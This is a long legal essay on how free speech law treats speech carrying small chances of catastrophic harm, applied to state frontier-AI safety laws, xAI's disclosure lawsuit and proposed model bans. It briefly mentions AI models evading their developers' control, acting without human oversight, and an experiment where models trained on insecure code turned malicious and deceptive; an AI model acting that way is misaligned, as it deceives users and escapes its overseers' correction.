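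However, he sided with Hand on very unlikely disasters. He wrote that if a harm is grave enough, "it should be regulable even though unlikely." He compared some dangerous speech to a truthful formula for poison gas, which is dangerous because it works, so competition among ideas is no remedy. He didn't think this would justify much censorship in practice, because the United States was so rich, secure and well informed that speech was very rarely dangerous.

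That judgment depends on the times, and Posner wrote it before the September 11 attacks. In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), he argued that terrorism could do such great harm that even a small chance of it can justify strong measures. According to *Pragmatism Trumps Suicide*, a New York Sun review of the book, he objected to judges who turn concepts like "imminent harm" and "prior restraint" into immutable rules. He thought the core values behind rights were fixed but the scope of their protection could change. On this view, a court could strengthen or weaken speech protection as the danger changed, which is what the judges in *Dennis* believed they were doing.

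### Masur's probability floor

Jonathan Masur argues that the Supreme Court has required a minimum probability of harm before the government may restrict speech. Scholars and lower courts had long assumed that conflicts between speech and national security called for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Masur sees the minimum as a correction for the government's control of the relevant information and people's exaggerated fear of vivid dangers.

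A floor used as a rule splits the decision into two steps. A judge first asks whether the harm is likely enough to count, without considering how bad it would be. If it is, the judge then weighs the expected harm against the burden on speech. With a floor of 1%, the judge would not weigh a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people.

This describes some of the Court's decisions well. The *Brandenburg* test requires that the crime be likely, and the Court threw out the order in *Nebraska Press* because nobody had shown the harm with enough certainty. But Masur wrote in 2007, and the Court has since accepted an "informed judgment" that lessons in law would help terrorists and a reasonable inference that China "might" take data from TikTok. The Court seems to require a minimum likelihood of harm before the government can punish advocacy or block publication by court order, but it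 seems to have no clear minimum for laws that burden speech in other ways.

A probability floor of 1% still protects speakers if officials or judges inflate a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, but not if they inflate it to 1 in 3. Hand was so sure of the danger in *Dennis* that even a floor of 30% would not have saved the defendants in his court. They needed a rule that made the government prove its estimate with evidence about the Communist Party in America.

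### Schauer and the precautionary principle

Environmental regulators often rely on the precautionary principle, which lets a government act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that the danger is real. Free speech law usually works the other way, and the speaker wins if the government can't show that the speech will cause harm. The law professor Frederick Schauer took up this conflict in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* (2009). He observes that in many free speech cases nobody doubts what the speech caused. A cross burned beside a Black family's home plainly causes fear, and the dispute is over whether the law may punish the burning. In other cases the main issue is causation. Publishing instructions for a bomb, for instance, may or may not increase the chance that someone will build one.

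Under a precautionary rule for speech, the government would only have to describe a believable path from the speech to a grave harm. The speaker would then have to show that the path was not a real danger, which few speakers could do. Gitlow could not have proved that none of the 16,000 copies of his Manifesto would ever inspire violence. In his opinion in that case, Sanford argued that a spark might smoulder into a great fire, which is essentially a precautionary argument. But censorship may have grave effects that nobody can prove in advance, so a consistent believer in precaution would have to guard against those as well.

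Schauer distinguishes between the effects of one act of speech and the effects of a whole class of such acts, and the difference matters a great deal for a probability floor. Suppose 1,000 websites publish instructions for a chemical weapon, and each creates an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A court that sets a floor of 1% will protect every website if it considers them one at a time, but if it considers them together it will find a 9.5% danger, far above the floor. It must then also add up the harm to free speech. If silencing one website does 50 units of harm, silencing all 1,000 does 50,000, and the government's case is much weaker than the 9.5% suggests unless the harm the websites might cause is very large.

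### Exceptions for disasters

Eugene Volokh thinks that protection for speech that gives people the means to commit crimes generally should not depend on how serious the crime is. According to Healy's summary of his 2005 proposal, Volokh reasons that speakers could not predict which information was legal, that judges have no easy way to separate serious harms from less serious ones, and that wherever judges drew the line, they would gradually move it down to cover smaller harms. Volokh accepts that people will sometimes die because of free speech.

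He makes one exception, for extraordinary harms such as nuclear or biological attacks that could kill tens of thousands of people. He thinks the exception won't spread, because judges can easily recognize these harms and will always see them as unusual.

Healy adopts the exception for people who urge others to commit such crimes. He thinks most people would say the government need not tolerate a call for a nuclear attack two weeks from now just because it has only a slight chance of success. He reads the ordinary Brandenburg test as requiring a "substantial chance" of crime within several days. For these harms, he would require only a "reasonable chance" of harm within the foreseeable future, "say, within a year." He rejects a full sliding scale, in which the required probability falls steadily as the harm grows, because it would give judges too much discretion and speakers too little warning.

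Healy illustrates the rule with two speakers. One stands on a street corner with a sign reading "Stop the Evil Empire—Nuke the U.S." The other, a retired five-star general, calls on a crowd of discontented munitions officers to set off chemical weapons in New York. Both call for mass murder, but the government may stop only the general, because his listeners have the means to carry it out and may do as he says.

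The sign shows why Healy requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm. Hand's formula would allow an arrest over the sign if a judge considered a nuclear attack grave enough, but Healy's rule would protect the sign no matter how grave the attack would be.

The general is a less useful example, because the government probably doesn't need a new exception to stop him. He is urging particular people to commit a particular crime and intends them to do it, which looks like solicitation as the Court defined it in *Hansen*. Greenawalt would also allow the government to punish him if he spoke to the officers privately. He would give less protection to speech that urges crimes in private, since other people can't answer a speech they never hear about and the police can't prepare for the crime. Healy doubts that judges could consistently separate private from public speech, given emails, offices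 and country clubs. The exception would matter most in cases between his two examples, such as a preacher with a few dozen followers who calls for an attack on a nuclear plant without knowing whether any of them could carry it out.

For those cases, "reasonable chance" is vague. Earlier in his article, Healy uses the phrase for the suspicion a police officer needs to briefly stop and pat down a pedestrian, which must rest on specific facts but need not be strong. He rejects that standard for ordinary advocacy because it does not justify even a full search. It is a low bar for sending someone to prison, though requiring specific facts would exclude pure speculation.

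The list of extraordinary harms is also less stable than Volokh hoped. His examples were attacks that kill tens of thousands of people. Four years later, Healy's list covered mass casualties, enormous destruction of property and "major disruption to the economy." A general strike would disrupt the economy, and Jacob Abrams went to prison for calling for one. Healy would still require a reasonable chance of success. Abrams's leaflet did not have one, but a large union's call for an illegal strike might.

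Healy's one-year limit is meant to prevent another *Dennis*, because he thinks forecasts beyond a year are too unreliable and too easy to abuse. The limit suits advocacy better than instructions. Healy does not cover instructions, though he thinks they are more likely to create dangers of this size. If a court applied the limit to cases like *The Progressive*, the limit would protect almost any article on building a hydrogen bomb, because building one takes years.

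### Krotoszynski's test of harm

Ronald Krotoszynski, a law professor, would protect much more speech. He thinks a speaker's rights should not depend on which crime the prosecutor picks. *Journal of Free Speech Law*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post with long excerpts from his 2026 essay *Gitlow Revisited*, begins with King Henry II of England, who asked his barons at Christmas in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a turbulent priest. Four of them murdered Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, on December 29. Krotoszynski writes that a modern prosecutor might lose an incitement case against the king but could avoid the Brandenburg test by charging him with solicitation or conspiracy.

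He proposes a single test for every crime that consists of speech, including solicitation, conspiracy, threats and disorderly conduct. The government would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the speech caused a serious social harm or was highly likely to cause one. Causing offence or having a bad tendency would not be enough. He draws on John Stuart Mill and on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

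Krotoszynski says that in every relevant Supreme Court case except *Dennis*, the speech had clearly caused such harm or had an obvious potential to cause it. He is right that the *Dennis* convictions fail his test, because the government never showed that the Communist Party's teaching had led anyone to do anything. But *Dennis* does not seem to be the only exception. New York offered no evidence that Gitlow's Manifesto had any effect, and three justices saw no obvious potential for harm in teaching the PKK to petition the United Nations. His claim holds only if cases like these don't count as relevant.

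The test would protect well against political prosecutions, because it rules out the conspiracy-law reasoning that Jackson used in *Dennis*, but it would protect poorly against catastrophes. Speech with a 20% chance of leading to a nuclear attack is not "highly likely" to do so, so the government could not prosecute the speaker unless the attack happened. Because Krotoszynski's rule governs only criminal punishment, the police could still watch the listeners and guard the weapons before then.

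### The rules applied to the same threats

The table applies Hand's formula and four of the proposals to five invented threats. In each, the speaker urges the crime and intends it, and restricting the speech does 50 units of harm, including harm from errors. The other settings are also invented. The discount rate is 4% and the floor is 1%. "Substantial" means at least 30%, "reasonable" at least 2%, and "highly likely" at least 75%. Healy's exception applies to harms of 1 million units or more.

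| Threat | Hand | Posner | Masur | Healy | Krotoszynski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,000 units, in a year | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Protect | Protect |
| 10% chance of 1,000 units, in 20 years | Restrict | Protect | Restrict | Protect | Protect |
| 5% chance of 1 million units, in a year | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Protect |
| 0.9% chance of 100 million units, in a year | Restrict | Restrict | Protect | Protect | Protect |
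| One-in-a-million chance of 100 million units, in a year | Restrict | Restrict | Protect | Protect | Protect |

Most people would probably want to restrict the speaker in the third row and protect the one in the last row. Masur's floor and Healy's exception would do both. But they would also protect the speaker in the fourth row, whose speech carries an expected harm of 900,000 units, 18 times that of the speech in the third row. Anyone who defends a floor has to explain why that speaker should be protected.

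### What a floor has to answer

Philosophers have debated a more general form of this problem, because donors and governments also have to choose between safe bets and tiny chances of enormous benefit. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a paper from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, sets out the main objections to ignoring small probabilities. Two are that any cut-off is arbitrary and that it seems odd for the principles of good decision-making to change suddenly at a particular probability.

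The law has a fairly good answer to both. It constantly uses arbitrary cut-offs, such as voting ages and filing deadlines, because people need to know in advance how it will treat them. A speaker can't consult a judge about the gravity of every possible consequence. Healy's levels at least come from the rules for searches and arrests, where courts have applied them for decades.

The fourth row of the table is harder to defend, because the floor there protects the more dangerous speech. That result is tolerable because a floor in free speech law limits only one kind of response. In the philosophers' version, a decision-maker treats an outcome below the floor as if it could not happen, whereas a court that protects a speaker does not decide whether the government may lock up the pathogens, guard the reactor or follow the people who attended the speech. If those measures can remove most of the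 danger, restricting the speech would add little. But if the speech itself supplies the one thing an attacker lacks, other measures may not be enough, and the floor could be a disastrous mistake.

A floor also invites arguments about how to describe the harm. The chance of a biological attack somewhere in the country might be 2%, while the chance of an attack on any particular city is well under 1%. The defendant will describe the harm narrowly and the prosecutor broadly. Rethink Priorities notes that, with the simplest kind of floor, every outcome falls below it if outcomes are divided finely enough. A similar problem arises when many people each contribute a little. In an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell, a billion people could each cut the risk of a fatal asteroid strike by one in a billion by making a moderate sacrifice. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million,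 nobody acts and everybody dies. A court would have to choose one description before applying a floor, such as all attacks of the kind the speaker urged, and then keep to it.

### What a formula without a floor has to answer

Without a minimum probability, an imaginary danger can outweigh real ones if someone describes it as large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet, which contains one dollar, and promises to return a billion dollars tomorrow. If you think the chance he is telling the truth is greater than one in a billion, handing over the wallet has a positive expected value, yet every sensible person refuses. A prosecutor who says that a pamphlet could conceivably start a nuclear war is asking the judge to give up the pamphleteer's liberty on similar reasoning.

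One proposal is that judges should assign lower probabilities to claims of greater harm. Suppose an official says that some speech has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths, and then raises the toll to a billion without new evidence. Expected deaths rise to 100,000 if the judge keeps the same probability, but stay at 100 if the judge cuts it a thousandfold because the new claim is that much harder to believe. This works only if judges lower their probability estimates at least as fast as officials raise the stakes, which Hand's formula does not require.

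Rethink Priorities has a better answer, which distinguishes known chances from guesses. At a properly run casino, a gambler knows that the chance of red in roulette is 18 in 38. At an unfamiliar and possibly crooked casino, the gambler's estimate combines the odds of a fair wheel with a guess about whether the wheel is fair. The asteroid example involves known small chances, and ignoring those is a mistake. Pascal's mugging involves only a guess, and human evidence is usually too coarse to distinguish a guess of one in a million from a guess of one in a billion. Rethink Priorities argues that in such cases people may sometimes reasonably treat the probability as zero. The floor is then the point where the evidence no longer supports a definite estimate, so it doesn't have to be a fixed number.

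This is the most promising kind of floor for speech cases, because courts already know how to exclude speculation. It would have protected the defendants in *Dennis*, since Hand could not have distinguished a 2% chance of revolution from a one-in-a-million chance on the evidence he had. It would probably also have protected *The Progressive*, because Warren had evidence that the article might save another country time but none about how likely the saved time was to cause a nuclear war. But some of the worst dangers are new, and because nobody has good evidence about a new danger, this floor would protect speakers most where the least is known.

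Posner drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In 2005 a member of the public told him in an online chat that he was probably more likely to be killed by a car than in a terrorist attack, and asked whether the government should ban cars. Posner asked how he could know which risk was greater. *Posner forgets himself again* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, mocked the answer as an abandonment of the cost-benefit methods that had made him famous. The complaint is fair, since a judge can't multiply by a probability that nobody can estimate. But Posner was right that a risk isn't necessarily low because nobody can estimate it. A court that can't estimate the chance of a disaster still has to decide whether the speaker or the government loses, and neither his formula nor Hand's settles which.

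## AI safety laws and lawsuits as speech cases

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some members of Congress want to ban certain systems. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely such catastrophes are, so officials who defend these laws face the difficulty Posner described. But a court reaches that difficulty only if the First Amendment covers what the law regulates, and it is unclear whether several things AI developers produce count as speech.

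Engineers write training code, which produces the model weights when it is run. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. The model generates outputs for its users, such as text and images. The developer may also publish reports on how dangerous the model is.

### Code and weights

In the 1990s, American judges first had to decide whether code is speech. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, even by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write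 and read, to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

Other appeals courts agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but they also considered what the code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit wrote that judges should consider a program's "functional capabilities" when assessing the government's interest. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did to a DVD, not any idea it expressed.

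In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper openly favors restricting dangerous models. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, teach and discuss with one another. They don't think it protects a model's weights, which may number in the trillions and instruct a machine rather than a person. They liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. That overstates the precedent, because the panel expressed no opinion on object code, which was not at issue in the case.

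Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but a law can burden speech by restricting a tool for speaking. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, though ink itself is not speech. A model's owner could argue that restricting weights burdens speech in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since Minnesota had singled out the press and a law about dangerous models would not. But it does mean that whether the First Amendment protects weights depends partly on whether it protects what people make with them.

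### Outputs

Discussion of whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs usually starts with *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson. They were inclined to think it does. They accepted that a program has no rights of its own, and relied mainly on its users' rights to speak with the program's help and to hear what it produces. The law professor Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, a model's output is not the speech of the company that built it, because nobody at the company decides what the output will be.

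Mark and Scher accept part of each view. They argue that someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking, just as a painter expresses something with a brush. A user has far less control over a model than a painter has over a brush, but Mark and Scher doubt that a court would deny protection because a tool is unpredictable. They don't expect courts to treat a model as a speaker in its own right. They also resist basing protection on listeners alone, arguing that a falling tree doesn't speak just because someone hears it. That seems to dismiss listeners' rights too quickly. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, whatever rights its authors abroad may have had. But that propaganda had human authors, so *Lamont* doesn't settle whether listeners' rights alone can protect a model's output.

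The answer probably varies with the output. A model's explanation of the causes of the First World War gives its user something to read, but a model that breaks into a hospital's computers isn't communicating with anyone, even if it does so by producing text that a computer executes.

In June 2026 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called for lawsuits that would treat both making and using frontier AI as protected expression. The argument is fairly strong for using a model to write or learn, for the reasons Volokh and his co-authors give. It is weaker for making one, because a developer could print its training code in a journal while obeying a law against running that code on an enormous scale.

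The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or AI output is speech. It may not need to soon, because a court can assume that the First Amendment applies and still uphold a law, as the justices did with the TikTok law.

### How the state laws define a catastrophe

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the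 model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature put the gravity in numbers and the probability in words. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones, but neither word means "likely." Suppose one model has a 90% chance of causing an incident that kills 40 people and does no other serious harm, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 60:

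- First model: 0.9 × 40 = 36 expected deaths, outside the definition.
- Second model: 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 expected deaths, inside the definition if a 1% risk is "material."

Unlike Masur's rule, which sets a minimum probability, California's definition sets a minimum gravity of harm. That minimum is far below the attacks killing tens of thousands that Volokh had in mind for his exception to free speech protection. A low threshold is easier to defend here because crossing it triggers a duty to report, not a ban.

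The definition also excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Judge Warren paid too little attention to whether information was already public in *The Progressive*, where some of the supposed secret was available in a library.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a stricter phrase. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the earlier bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is close to "likely" in the Brandenburg test. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended text, in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition instead, so a risk can now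 count without being probable.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

### What developers have to disclose

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, which the state keeps confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Imminence only shortens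 the deadline here, whereas in advocacy cases it decides whether the government may act at all.

New York allows 72 hours for incident reports and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its law also comes closest to a licence, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The law lists names, addresses, owners and contacts for the statement, so filing it resembles registering a company more than passing a safety test. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office," which a developer could attack as open-ended if the regulator demanded much more.

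Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

### The speech rule for compelled reports

These reports are the clearest example of speech in AI regulation, because the state is telling a company what to write about. A law that dictates content normally faces strict scrutiny. Commercial speech, which is roughly advertising and other speech tied to a sale, gets less protection. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe two tests for it:

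- Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without being more extensive than necessary.
- Under *Zauderer* (1985), the state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

Neither test requires a judge to multiply a harm's gravity by its probability. Gravity helps show that the state's interest is important, and probability enters less directly. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a state restricting commercial speech must show that the harms it cites are real and that the law will reduce them to a material degree. Hand's word "necessary" implies a similar requirement.

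Under *Zauderer*, doubt about a harm's probability can work against the state by making a required disclosure controversial. Courts have blocked required cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about the risk of AI catastrophe. A state that acts before the evidence is settled is therefore more likely to face the stricter test, which is the reverse of the precautionary principle.

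Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are the most serious threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. In the other case, it blocked a law that required online businesses to report on risks to children, because the law made them "opine on and mitigate" those risks. SB 53 also makes companies assess a risk and describe what they do about it.

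SB 53 differs from the blocked laws, which made companies pass judgment on other people's speech. A developer that tests whether its model can help someone build a virus is not judging anyone's opinions. The law also lets each developer choose its own thresholds for danger and reach its own conclusions, so a company that thinks the risk is negligible can say so. In *X Corp.* the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish policies they already had, and the California legislature found that the major AI developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily.

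California's argument is weaker in linking the reports to a sale. Commercial speech gets less protection partly because it helps buyers choose, but most of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not the developer's customers. If a court applied strict scrutiny for that reason, California could still argue that requiring reports is one of the mildest steps a state can take against a catastrophe. It could not count on the deference that Roberts gave federal officials in *Humanitarian Law Project*, because in *Landmark* the Supreme Court refused to treat a state legislature's finding of danger as conclusive.

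SB 53 bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company called the risk of disaster one in a million, the state would struggle to prove the estimate false, because nobody can prove the true probability. The state could enforce the ban much more easily against a company that hid a failed test. The good-faith exception also keeps the state from punishing an honest low estimate, because doing so would come close to requiring companies to share the legislature's fears.

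### xAI's lawsuit over training data

No court has yet ruled on whether these catastrophe laws violate the First Amendment. The most important pending case on AI disclosure is about a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. California defends the law as a way to inform consumers, and the dispute does not depend on the chance of a disaster.

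Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, for example when a buyer wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had also argued that the state was really trying to influence its models' viewpoints, citing a remark about biased data. Bernal replied that the remark came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator.

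Bernal was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later, once there was evidence on how much the summaries help consumers.

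xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why groups that care about catastrophic risk became involved. If the judges apply strict scrutiny in broad terms, companies could use the ruling against SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. According to the article, nearly any disclosure law could then be at risk. That is probably too strong, since the Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to some compelled reports since 2024 while other disclosure laws survived. A brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that the summaries are commercial speech. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief on California's side, from a free speech organization at Columbia University. It argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about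 products.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the first brief, told Transformer that xAI would probably lose, but that a win would be bad enough to justify the effort of preventing it. His argument follows Hand's formula, with the loss of transparency laws as the grave but unlikely harm.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the judges had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

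### Licences, secrecy and bans

Some proposals would restrict what developers can do instead of requiring them to report. Under the approval system that Mark and Scher discuss, a developer would need the government's permission to train a model, offer access to it or release its weights, much as drug companies need permission to sell a drug.

If a court treats releasing an AI model as speech, an approval system is a prior restraint. Licensing rules for speech can be constitutional if they contain safeguards that the Supreme Court developed in cases on subjects such as film censorship. The rules must provide clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think approval rules for AI could meet these conditions. But they also want companies to demonstrate safety through extensive testing before they get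 permission, as with drugs, which puts the burden on the developer. The two requirements conflict when nobody can estimate the chance of disaster, because the developer then loses under drug-style approval but the government loses under the speech safeguards.

A court could avoid the conflict by treating the system as content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone says. The safeguards would then be unnecessary. This approach suits some of the dangers in SB 53's definition better than others. A test of whether a model can hack a bank without help, or escape its developer's control, measures what the model does, so the reasoning of *Corley* fits fairly well. But a test of whether it will explain how to make nerve gas measures what it tells a person, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court applied a more demanding standard because the law depended on what the plaintiffs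 said to the PKK.

Mark and Scher call bioweapon instructions "more akin" to conduct, but elsewhere they concede that the instructions would still be speech. They also raise the objection that their own proposal might change what models say about politics, because safety training to pass a required test can have side effects on unrelated subjects. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and some then gave malicious and deceptive answers in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

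Mark and Scher rely on *Humanitarian Law Project* for open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model's weights. In their view, a dangerous open model would give terrorists resources just as legal training would. But the decision did not reach people acting independently of a listed terrorist group, and a developer that posts weights publicly coordinates with nobody. The case better supports a narrower point they also make, that the government may act on a future harm without proving that an attack is near.

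The proposal with the weakest prospects would classify AI research as secret, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Research papers are clearly speech, and an order against publishing one would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher accept that meeting that standard would take hard evidence. Scientists can also keep secrets without an order. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers on atomic research, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead of graphite, and never obtained enough of it.

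Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, but neither ban is law.

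A ban on building a system is easier to defend than a ban on publishing one. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the case of a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court applied what is now called intermediate scrutiny to a law that regulated conduct and burdened expression only incidentally. Training a model is at least as far from ordinary expression as burning a draft card in protest. If a court thought training was not expression at all, Congress would need only a rational basis for the ban. But if the law banned systems based on what they can tell people, it would probably face strict scrutiny.

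| Measure | Rule likely to govern | Does gravity count? | Does probability count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* | No | No |
| Safety frameworks and reports | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny | Yes, as part of the state's interest | Yes, because the risk must be real and the law must reduce it |
| Approval before release | Licensing safeguards, or intermediate scrutiny if content-neutral | Yes, as part of the government's interest | Yes, but the burden of proof may decide the case |
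| Secrecy for research | Pentagon Papers standard | Yes, but it is not enough alone | Yes, close to certainty |
| Ban on building a system | Intermediate scrutiny, or none | Yes, as part of the government's interest | A reasonable inference may be enough, as in *TikTok* |

The Brandenburg test governs none of them, because none punishes anyone for urging a crime.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

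On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's November 2026 report, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

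The plaintiffs are private organizations, but the companies could still raise the First Amendment. The merchants in *Claiborne Hardware* were private too, and the Supreme Court set aside the judgment they had won, because a court order is an act of the government. The companies would have difficulty persuading a judge that an order against training a model stops speech as well as an industrial process. Their argument would be stronger if the order also kept them from publishing research or offering the public a model that people use to write.

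If a judge did treat the order as a prior restraint, the plaintiffs would have to show that harm was nearly certain, and the gravity of the harm could not make up for a low probability. They would also lack the specific legislation that White wanted in the Pentagon Papers case, because general rules on unfair business practices do not mention AI or catastrophe.

In one respect, the executives' warnings are better evidence than Hand had in *Dennis*. The government in that case controlled most of the information about the danger and had reason to exaggerate it, whereas AI executives know their own systems well and normally have a commercial reason to play the danger down. But they may also have reasons to exaggerate it, since a frightening product sounds powerful. A general forecast about the technology also doesn't show how much danger a particular model adds, or how much of the danger an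 order against five American companies would remove.

If a public estimate of the chance of disaster can become the main evidence in court for shutting a company down, its lawyers will advise executives to stop giving estimates. The public would then hear less from the people who know the systems best. SB 53 would not make up for that loss, because it requires companies to publish risk assessments but not to give a numerical estimate of the chance of disaster.

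## A ban on releasing a dangerous AI model, tested under each rule

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of an AI model that a federal agency has tested and found capable of giving serious help with mass-casualty attacks. The developer may still sell access to the model from its own servers, where it can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, and it may publish whatever it likes about the model. An American company has such a model and wants to post the weights online for anyone to download.

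Congress has not passed such a law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The numbers in this example are invented. One estimate is that publishing the weights adds a 1% chance, over ten years, of an attack that kills a million people. A more sceptical estimate is 0.01%. Over the same ten years, the ban harms free speech and research as much as 500 deaths would. The figure of 500 deaths is the hardest to defend, because nobody knows how to compare speech with lives, but anyone who supports or opposes the ban is making some such comparison.

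- At 1%: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.
- At 0.01%: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths.

Hand's formula allows the ban on the 1% estimate and forbids it on the 0.01% estimate. The two sides balance at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

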